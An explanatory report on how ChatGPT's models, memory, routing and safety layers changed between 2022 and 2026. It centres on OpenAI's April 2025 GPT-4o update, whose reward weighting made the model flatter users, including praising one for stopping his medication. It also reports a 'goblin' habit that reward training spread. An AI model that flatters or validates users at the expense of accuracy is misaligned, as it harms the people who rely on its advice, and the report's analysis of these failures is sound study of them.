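# What ChatGPT's changes since 2022 show about the reliability of deployed chat models

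## What ChatGPT consists of and how it changed from 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT is a chat service that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. At first it was a single language model that replied to what people typed in a text box. In 2026 the name covers a family of models, hidden instructions, stored memories, connections to people's email and bank accounts, and agents that keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI can change any of these at any time without renaming the product.

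A researcher who asks ChatGPT a thousand questions in March tests one combination of parts, and OpenAI may have changed some of them by April. How well the March results still apply depends on which parts changed and how much each one affects the answers.

### One message, from the text box to the answer

Suppose a paying subscriber types "Is the clinic open on Monday?" in December 2026. Taken alone, nobody could answer that. Which clinic? Which Monday?

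ChatGPT adds other text before a user's message when it sends the message to the model. The system prompt comes first. It contains OpenAI's directions on things like tone, format and tool use, and users normally don't see it. Next come custom instructions, which are preferences a user saves once for all chats. In July 2026, the limit on these rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for subscribers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated log of changes to the app. Instructions from different places can conflict, so OpenAI sets an order of precedence in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Since September 2025 the order has been Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a separate log for the models. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule.

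In February 2024 OpenAI began testing a memory feature that let users tell ChatGPT what to remember. By June 2026 ChatGPT was choosing and revising the memories automatically, at first for subscribers in the United States, and it could also draw on past chats, saved files and, for some people, Gmail. In the example, ChatGPT has to get the clinic from memory. If the user changed clinics in the summer and the memory is out of date, ChatGPT will use the wrong clinic even if the rest of the system works correctly.

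The next part is the choice of model and of thinking time, which is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. A component that makes this choice for the user is called a router. Much of this choice depends on the user's plan. From October 2026 the ordinary Chat tab ran GPT-6 Luna for people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, and GPT-6 Sol for those on Plus, Pro and the business plans. Between August 2025 and September 2026 ChatGPT also moved individual messages from a quick model to a reasoning model when the question seemed to need it. OpenAI ended this switching for Free and Go users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro users on 14 September 2026, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

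Subscribers now set the thinking time with a slider that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The Japanese version of the announcement, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), adds that one model now gives Plus and Pro users both instant and reasoned answers, and that a billion people use ChatGPT every week. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* is sceptical about the slider because users had largely ignored the earlier menu of models. If users ignore the slider too, most of them get OpenAI's default, and a test at the highest setting measures ChatGPT in a form that few people use.

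ChatGPT handles some messages outside its usual process. Since April 2026, it can give a "fast answer" to a common factual question when it has a high-confidence response ready. Fast answers don't use memory or past chats. In July 2026, ChatGPT switched users who reached the usage limit on GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, a fallback model that the menu didn't list.

The model then writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model writes working notes before the answer. To find the clinic's hours, the model needs a tool. It writes a search request in a fixed format, other software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues writing. It may repeat these steps several times. ChatGPT can run code, read a calendar, send an email or buy something in the same way.

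Separate safety checks monitor conversations. For the GPT-5.6 series, OpenAI strengthened its protections against higher-risk activity, sensitive requests about hacking and repeated misuse, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models, came with monitoring that can pause or stop a conversation if an agent seems to have misread its instructions. Since January 2026, another model has estimated from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18, and accounts judged to belong to minors get extra safeguards. One signal in the estimate is the hours at which the owner usually logs in, so two people who type the same words may face different limits because they use ChatGPT at different times of day.

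Finally the answer appears, sometimes in stages, since GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking or searching and add more findings later.

If ChatGPT says a clinic is open and it turns out to be shut, the cause could be an outdated memory, an old web page, too little thinking time, or invention by the model. These errors look the same on the screen. OpenAI has added a Sources button that lists memories and past chats used in a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

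### What training settles beforehand

All of this happens in seconds or minutes, around a model whose training ended some time before. Training has two main stages.

In pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the values slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a base model. It has learned grammar, facts, code and much about how arguments are structured, but it continues a text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. Its knowledge also stops at a cutoff date, which can change even if the model's name doesn't. In January 2025, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and kept the name.

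Post-training gives the base model its manner and rules of conduct. The developers first train it on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from human ratings, from a second model trained to predict those ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. This process can reinforce behavior that nobody at the company wanted, if that behavior earns high scores. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model flatter its users. Post-training costs much less than pretraining, so most of the many updates that don't change a model's name are probably post-training changes, though OpenAI seldom specifies.

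A behaviour can start as a system instruction and later be trained into the model. OpenAI launched study mode, a tutoring setting, in July 2025 and built it from custom system instructions, which are quick to write and undo. It warned that this approach could produce inconsistent results between conversations, and it planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

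### The app and the API

Developers can also use OpenAI's models through the API (application programming interface). Their software sends text to a model they specify, and they pay by the token. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Developers write the instructions and set the amount of reasoning. ChatGPT's system prompt, memories and model menu don't apply.

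The API, unlike the app, also distinguishes between snapshots and aliases. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that stays the same while the snapshot behind it changes. On 27 March 2025 OpenAI improved GPT-4o in ChatGPT and put the new version behind the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest. Programs that called the alias got the new version from then on, even though their code hadn't changed, while programs that called a dated snapshot kept the old behaviour. OpenAI said that a dated snapshot of the new version would follow within weeks.

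ChatGPT users have, in effect, only aliases, which are names that can stay the same when the model changes. OpenAI updated the model called "GPT-5.5 Instant" on 28 May 2026 and again on 24 June without changing its name.

Researchers like the API because a script can send it thousands of questions and because its model snapshots do not change, but testing the API is not the same as testing the app. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API unchanged, so researchers could continue experiments on a model that the app no longer offered. The name "GPT-6.2 Sol" refers to at least two versions of a model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, reported that OpenAI released Sol on 17 November 2026 together with the larger GPT-6.2 Astra. Both went to developers, to the coding tool Codex and to ChatGPT Work, the part of the app for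 longer tasks. A week later, the Chat tab received a version of Sol tuned for chat, with gains in image understanding, instruction following and web research, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*. Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) likewise describes it as a version for everyday conversation. A score for the version that developers use is therefore only indirect evidence about the one that most subscribers talk to.

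The API changes too. In February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API at the same time. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*, a page in a software directory, OpenAI flagged two changes in GPT-6.2 that developers should test in their existing software: how the model's reasoning carries over when someone edits the earlier part of a conversation, and how it handles top-level instructions. OpenAI's *Release notes* cover both products, so each entry is labelled API or ChatGPT. On 10 November 2026 there was one of each. API customers could now keep GPT-6 Luna's processing inside India, Japan or Australia, and business owners got a new hub in ChatGPT.

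People who have never opened ChatGPT can also notice changes to it through other companies' products. 9to5Mac reported that with iOS 26, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in handling the requests that Siri and Apple's writing tools pass on to ChatGPT.

### The chronology

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's two logs. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, the Urdu edition of the app's log. The table does not list every change, and many of the rollouts took days or weeks to reach everyone.

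| Date | Change | Layer changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Nov 2022 | Launch with a GPT-3.5 model, text only | Model |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 for Plus subscribers | Model |
| 23 Mar 2023 | Plugins: web browsing, running code, outside services | Tools |
| 20 Jul 2023 | Custom instructions | Instructions |
| 25 Sep 2023 | Voice conversations and image input | Inputs and outputs |
| 16 Oct 2023 | Image generation with DALL·E 3 | Tools |
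| 6 Nov 2023 | Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build for a purpose | Instructions, tools |
| 13 Feb 2024 | First test of memory | Memory |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | Model |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models | Model, thinking time |
| 14 Jan 2025 | Scheduled tasks, in beta | Tools |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Withdrawal of a GPT-4o update | Model |
| 3 Jun 2025 | Free users' answers begin to draw on recent chats | Memory |
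| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5, with automatic switching | Model, router |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Purchases inside a chat, in the US | Tools |
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Model |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2; automatic switching ends for Free and Go | Model, router |
| 22 Jan 2026 | More conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant | Instructions |
| 3 and 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, then GPT-5.4 Thinking | Model |
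| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5; its Instant version becomes the default on 5 May | Model |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol for paid plans; ChatGPT Work | Model, tools |
| 6 Aug 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol with slider; GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go | Model, thinking time |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, for a limited set of organisations | Model |
| 14 Sep 2026 | Automatic switching ends for Plus and Pro, except for safety | Router |
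| 7 Oct 2026 | GPT-6 in the Chat tab, with interactive answers | Model, inputs and outputs |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Work, Codex and the API | Model |
| 24 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol, tuned for chat, in the Chat tab | Model |

In the first two years OpenAI mostly added parts to ChatGPT. From 2025 on it also replaced them quickly and moved the product from answering towards acting. In September 2025 ChatGPT could buy from American sellers on the marketplace Etsy. ChatGPT Work, from July 2026, carries out longer jobs across a person's files and apps. Since August 2026 it can also operate some websites on which the person has signed in, with a request for confirmation before consequential steps such as a payment. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents with their own cloud computer that keep working between conversations. Errors can have more serious consequences when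 ChatGPT acts, because a wrong answer about a clinic's hours may waste a trip, while an agent that books the wrong clinic has also made an appointment in the person's name.

OpenAI's log for the ChatGPT app has entries on 128 separate days from November 2025 to October 2026, with about 200 items in total. For the calendar year 2025, it has entries on 80 days, with about 100 items. These are minimum figures, because the English edition lacks the 23 April 2026 entry on GPT-5.5, a major release. OpenAI also keeps a log for its models, and neither log is complete. The arrival of o1-preview appears only in the models' log, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 appear only in the app's. Neither log would include a silent update, meaning one that affects behaviour but that OpenAI doesn't publicly tie to a named version and a date.

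Most of the 200 items, such as those about sticker packs, payment methods in Vietnam and the width of images on Android, have no bearing on whether an answer is right. The default model for someone on the Free plan who never changed a setting is a better measure. Between November 2025 and October 2026, that model was GPT-5.1 Instant, then GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant once each and GPT-5.5 Instant twice without renaming them, and it changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through the system prompt. In total, OpenAI announced eleven changes in about eleven months, and the longest gap between them was around two months. A study of the free product that takes three months to run and another three to write up will therefore describe a model that its readers can no longer use.

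### The note of 12 August 2024

On 12 August 2024 OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4o, jokingly describing the changes as "Bug fixes and performance improvements", a stock phrase in app stores. It said it would like to tell users exactly how the model's responses differed, but that working out how to measure and communicate such differences in detail was still a research problem. OpenAI did know from experiments and comments that users tended to prefer the new version. It described its method as continually adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research techniques, guided by user feedback and offline evaluations (tests on a fixed set of prompts, without live users).

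The note is candid but odd compared with ordinary software, where a programmer who changes a line can usually say what it does. The company had changed the training, confirmed that people liked the result, and released it to the public without describing what was different. People can prefer an answer because it is clearer, because it is friendlier, or because it agrees with them, so their preference alone doesn't show what changed.

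Later entries are often longer, but not always. On 5 November 2024 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o mini but did not say what had changed. On 24 June 2026 it said that responses from an updated GPT-5.5 Instant should feel more "tasteful and cohesive", with less templated formatting. Two days later it reported that a new dictation model had a word error rate at least 10% lower than before in the top languages it tested. Dictation can be checked against the words that the person spoke. Much of what people want from a chat model has no right answer to check against, and OpenAI still uses adjectives to describe changes of that kind.

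### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a chat model reliable may mean that it is correct, that it is consistent, or that it is stable.

Correctness means that the answer is true, the code works, or the advice is sound. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, usually measures the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt.

Consistency describes how the same version performs over repeated attempts. A chat model's answers vary because the software picks each token partly by chance, weighted by probabilities the model computes, and because searches and memories can give the model different material each time. OpenAI has published one measure of consistency, "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all four attempts. OpenAI reported that o3-pro, a reasoning model from June 2025, scored higher on this measure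 than o1-pro and o3 in mathematics, science and programming.

The stricter 4/4 rule can distinguish between models that score the same on an ordinary benchmark. Let *p* be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly on one attempt. An ordinary benchmark estimates the average of *p* over all the questions, while the 4/4 score estimates the average of *p*⁴ if the attempts are independent. A model with *p* = 0.9 on every question scores 90% on the ordinary benchmark but about 66% under the 4/4 rule. A model that always gets nine questions in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong scores 90% on both. The two models call for different precautions. Users of the first can ask a question three times, and the majority of the attempts will be right about 97% of the time. The second repeats its mistakes, so users have to learn which questions not to ask it.

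Stability means that a product behaves the same way after an update as it did before. Researchers call the opposite drift, a change over time in how a service behaves under the same name. Average scores are bad at revealing drift. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and an update fixes all ten errors but introduces ten new ones, the score stays at 90% even though 20 answers have changed. For a teacher or programmer who had built something on one of the ten newly wrong answers, the update would be a failure. Stability isn't always desirable, because correcting an error also changes the product's behavior. But users can weigh the gains against the losses only if somebody reports both, and OpenAI did not give a figure in either of its logs, across nearly four years of entries, for the share of answers that an update to its chat models had changed.

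## How the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users

On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday the company knew the release had gone wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When a Reddit user said he was going to stop taking his medication, ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Another user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential".

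OpenAI published two posts about the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, is short and mostly an apology. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May 2025, describes how the company trains an update, what each check before release showed, and why it launched this one anyway. It also lists effects worse than flattery: the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week.

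### How OpenAI builds an update

Between May 2024 and the April 2025 incident, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness without changing the model's name. Each involved new post-training. Engineers test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate it for launch.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI tested versions of the April update. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on live users. The winner was called HH internally.

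The part of the training recipe that matters most here is the reward signals, the scores that answers receive during reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses several signals because it wants answers to be correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. These aims can conflict, so the relative weight of the signals shapes how the finished model behaves.

OpenAI's candidate improvements for the April update included better use of feedback, improved memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This made sense because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

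### A worked example with two signals

Suppose a user describes a weak business plan and the model tries two answers, scored here with invented numbers. The candid answer, which points out the flaw, scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval. The flattering answer, which praises the plan, scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user approval.

Let *w* be the weight on approval, so that the main signal gets the remaining 1 − *w*. The totals are:

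- candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one when 0.7*w* exceeds 0.2, or when *w* is above about 0.29. At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.66, so training makes the model more candid. A modest increase in the weight to 0.4 changes those scores to 0.64 and 0.72, so training makes the model more flattering instead.

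The same arithmetic shows how changes that each look harmless can cause a failure together. Suppose approval starts with an effective weight of 0.10 and each of three changes adds 0.08. Any one change raises the weight to 0.18 and any two raise it to 0.26, so an engineer who tests them singly or in pairs finds that the candid answer still scores higher. All three raise it to 0.34, and the flattering answer scores higher. Real changes are unlikely to add up so neatly. Memory and fresher data aren't reward weights, so if they contributed, they did it less directly, for instance by changing which answers the model tried.

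More generally, if the candid answer leads by *a* on the main signal and the flattering answer leads by *b* on approval, the flattering answer scores higher overall once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). In arithmetic *a* is large, because a wrong sum fails an automatic check. When someone asks whether to quit a job, no check that reliable can separate a sound answer from a pleasing one. If *a* is only 0.05 and *b* stays at 0.5, a weight of 0.1 is enough to favor the flattering answer. On this model, flattery should appear first in conversations about plans and feelings. The examples that users posted fit this prediction, but they may not be representative, because few people post screenshots of correct sums.

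### What each check showed

Testing changes one at a time can miss problems that appear only when they are combined, but OpenAI also tested the combined update and could have caught the flattery then.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it required before deployment tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

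The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects like suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track overall progress. For its most advanced models, it added tests for severe risks such as biological weapons and had outside testers attack the models. A sycophantic model can pass all these tests because the people it harms ask ordinary questions and like the answers.

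In the A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH did best of the candidates, because people preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had just added thumbs ratings to the training rewards, so the test partly measured what the training had aimed at, and that part couldn't expose a fault in the ratings. In the worked example, switching from the candid answer to the flattering one raises approval from 0.4 to 0.9, which an A/B test would record as a large improvement.

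Only the least formal check picked up the problem. Before a launch, experienced staff talk with the new model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them reported that the April version felt slightly off.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. They also report that three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal record. OpenAI had a bad report from people who knew the model well and good results from its other tests. It launched the update on the strength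 of those results, which it later called "the wrong call", and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, Willison (2025) regards releasing the update despite testers' concerns as the biggest mistake of the episode. I think the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Testers who say a model "feels off" will sometimes be wrong, and OpenAI hasn't published how often such concerns had been unfounded before.

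### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its log entry for that Friday, the company mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in technical subjects and "subtle changes" to the way the model responded, but not the new reward signal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

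Complaints began at once. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days. On 27 April, Altman conceded in a post that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying" (quoted in Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*).

Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was the fastest fix available because it required no training. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) includes both versions, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

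This could only reduce the flattery, because training had built it into the model. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

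The version OpenAI restored also tended to flatter users. It was the late March release, known internally as GG, and it was among "the last couple of" updates Altman had criticised. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version was live for less than a week, so it can't be the main explanation for conversations that ran for weeks or months. GG was the default before and after it.

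### How well OpenAI's explanation holds up

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". This caution was sensible because the company's explanation had already changed. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, first blamed a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the message's line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and observers reported that the line had been there since long before the update. On 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it blamed a combination of changes, and its main example was the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

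Other accounts agree with OpenAI about the cause, but they rely on OpenAI or its employees. Employees told the New York Times that teams had examined what went into HH and found that training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They were probably describing the same internal investigation more bluntly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also attributes the flattery to the greater weight given to user satisfaction, and quotes OpenAI's post as its evidence.

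If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain why the March version, GG, also flattered people. OpenAI had been trying to make GPT-4o's personality more intuitive for some time, and that may have been enough to cause flattery. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, whose title includes the claim that training models to be warm "can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy". On that view, the April reward signal worsened an existing fault.

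OpenAI also described the thumbs data in two different ways. In its April post, the company presented such feedback as a normal part of teaching its models, but in its May post it called the feedback an "additional reward signal" that the update had introduced. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the ratings for a couple of years, seemed to be using them this way for the first time. OpenAI may have used them earlier for something less direct, such as choosing training examples, and only started rewarding the model for them with this update, but neither post settles this.

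An experiment could test whether the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI would repeat the April training twice, once with every change except that signal and once with the signal alone, and measure sycophancy each time. If the flattery appeared only in the run with the signal, the signal would be the cause. If it appeared only when all the changes were combined, the May post's explanation that they caused it together would be right. Neither of OpenAI's posts about the update reports such runs, and outsiders can't do them without GPT-4o's base model, the training data, and the reward signals with their weights. OpenAI also didn't publish a sycophancy score for the April update or the March version, so nobody outside the company knows how much worse the April update was.

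The general explanation, that user approval outweighed candour, seems to me well supported. It explains why the update did so well in the A/B test and why users complained about flattery rather than other faults, such as bad arithmetic. I am much less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI did publish scores when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had rated responses in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the rating as a reward signal, so that training now pushed against flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that came with the model, gives these results on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better:

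| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, quick model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

On fixed test prompts, the quick model's sycophancy fell by about 64%. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured a random sample of real responses and found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. The similar results are encouraging, because a model that had only learned to handle test prompts would have done worse with real users.

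OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train the model and to evaluate it, but doesn't say whether the same grader produced both sets of scores. If it did, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that grader recognises, while still flattering users in subtler ways. OpenAI also used the latest GPT-4o as the baseline, so the figures don't show how much sycophancy has changed since the version that caused the scandal.

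Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH also remained. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Tests of behaviour that partly overlaps with sycophancy also showed both improvement and decline. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations, and introduces a test for emotional reliance. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 Instant, released that November, did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, but still better than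 the August version.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), an outside study, put several kinds of pressure on models that take images as well as text and counted their sycophantic answers. One of them was GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that had been in ChatGPT since March as an option for free users and a fallback for subscribers who reached their limits. Each cell below gives the percentage of sycophantic answers for a single exchange, then for a conversation of several turns. The row names come from the paper.

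| Pressure | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 78.9 / 68.1 | 60.4 / 60.4 | 30.8 / 40.3 |
| Belief | 30.3 / 36.7 | 35.8 / 54.7 | 12.3 / 18.5 |
| Conviction | 17.9 / 23.9 | 14.4 / 42.1 | 9.7 / 9.1 |
| Authority | 51.0 / 47.0 | 52.3 / 42.8 | 17.5 / 26.0 |
| Social | 39.0 / 44.2 | 37.5 / 56.1 | 14.6 / 24.4 |

In single exchanges, GPT-5.4 mini's sycophancy rate ranges from 18% to 79% depending on the pressure, and from about 19% to 61% depending on the set of questions. Any single sycophancy rate quoted for a model therefore reflects the tester's choice of pressure and questions. Google's Gemini model did best in every row, which suggests that high rates aren't unavoidable in chat models. But these artificial tests apply deliberate pressure, so they can't show how often ChatGPT flatters people in ordinary use.

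TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that they could get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, if they kept pushing. The university says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

These figures can't be read as a single trend from 2025 to 2026, because the outside tests use different questions from OpenAI's, and OpenAI's own safety scores shift as it revises its policies, graders and test sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones. Some reported improvements have no score. For example, Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a claim that the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant reduced sycophancy, but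 OpenAI's release note for the update doesn't mention this change.

On 29 October 2026, eighteen months after the rollback, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to make its answers more concise and less flattering. The notice, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, includes no measurement of how flattering GPT-6 had been or how much the update helped. The update applied to people on the Free and Go plans and to those who use ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the same main model, but when they reach their GPT-6 message limits, they switch to a fallback model that did get the update.

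## How a rewarded habit spread from one release to the next

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because users noticed the change at once. The company took months to trace another fault, which was that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) reports that when one user wanted to move a presentation from PowerPoint to Keynote, ChatGPT called the conversion "just a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie".

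OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of one optional personality. The post contains more measurements than OpenAI published about the flattery. They suggest that a reward changed the model's behaviour in conversations where OpenAI had never applied it.

### From a word count to a reward signal

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the level alarming at the time. It hasn't published the underlying rate, so the 175% increase could be, for example, a rise from four mentions per million answers to eleven.

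The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time OpenAI found that the mentions clustered in "Nerdy", a personality setting users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

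Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its relative rate:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
- everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average non-Nerdy response, so the total depends heavily on how many people choose the setting. If Nerdy went from 1% to 2.5% of responses and the model stayed the same, mentions across ChatGPT would rise by about 65%. The ratio also can't separate the effects of the prompt and training, since a request for playful language will produce some goblins in any model.

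OpenAI then used Codex to compare how each reward signal in training had scored answers to the same task with and without creature words. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by the words would do so in roughly half. The post doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. Answers that mention goblins are probably also more playful in other ways, so rescoring the same answers with "goblin" changed to "glitch" would show how much of the advantage came from the word.

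The best evidence that the habit spread is a comparison OpenAI made during training. It tracked mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which users' choices can't explain. The increases in number can still be very different. If training doubles the Nerdy rate from 78 to 156 mentions per thousand answers, for example, it also doubles the rate elsewhere, but only from one to two. Nerdy's share of all mentions would stay at two thirds, so anyone who watched only that share would miss the spread.

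### How the habit outgrew its setting

Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, so rewarding a playful answer that happens to call a software bug a goblin also makes the word "goblin" more likely. These effects cancel out for words that appear equally often in good and bad answers, but a word that appears slightly more often in high-scoring answers becomes a little more likely many times over.

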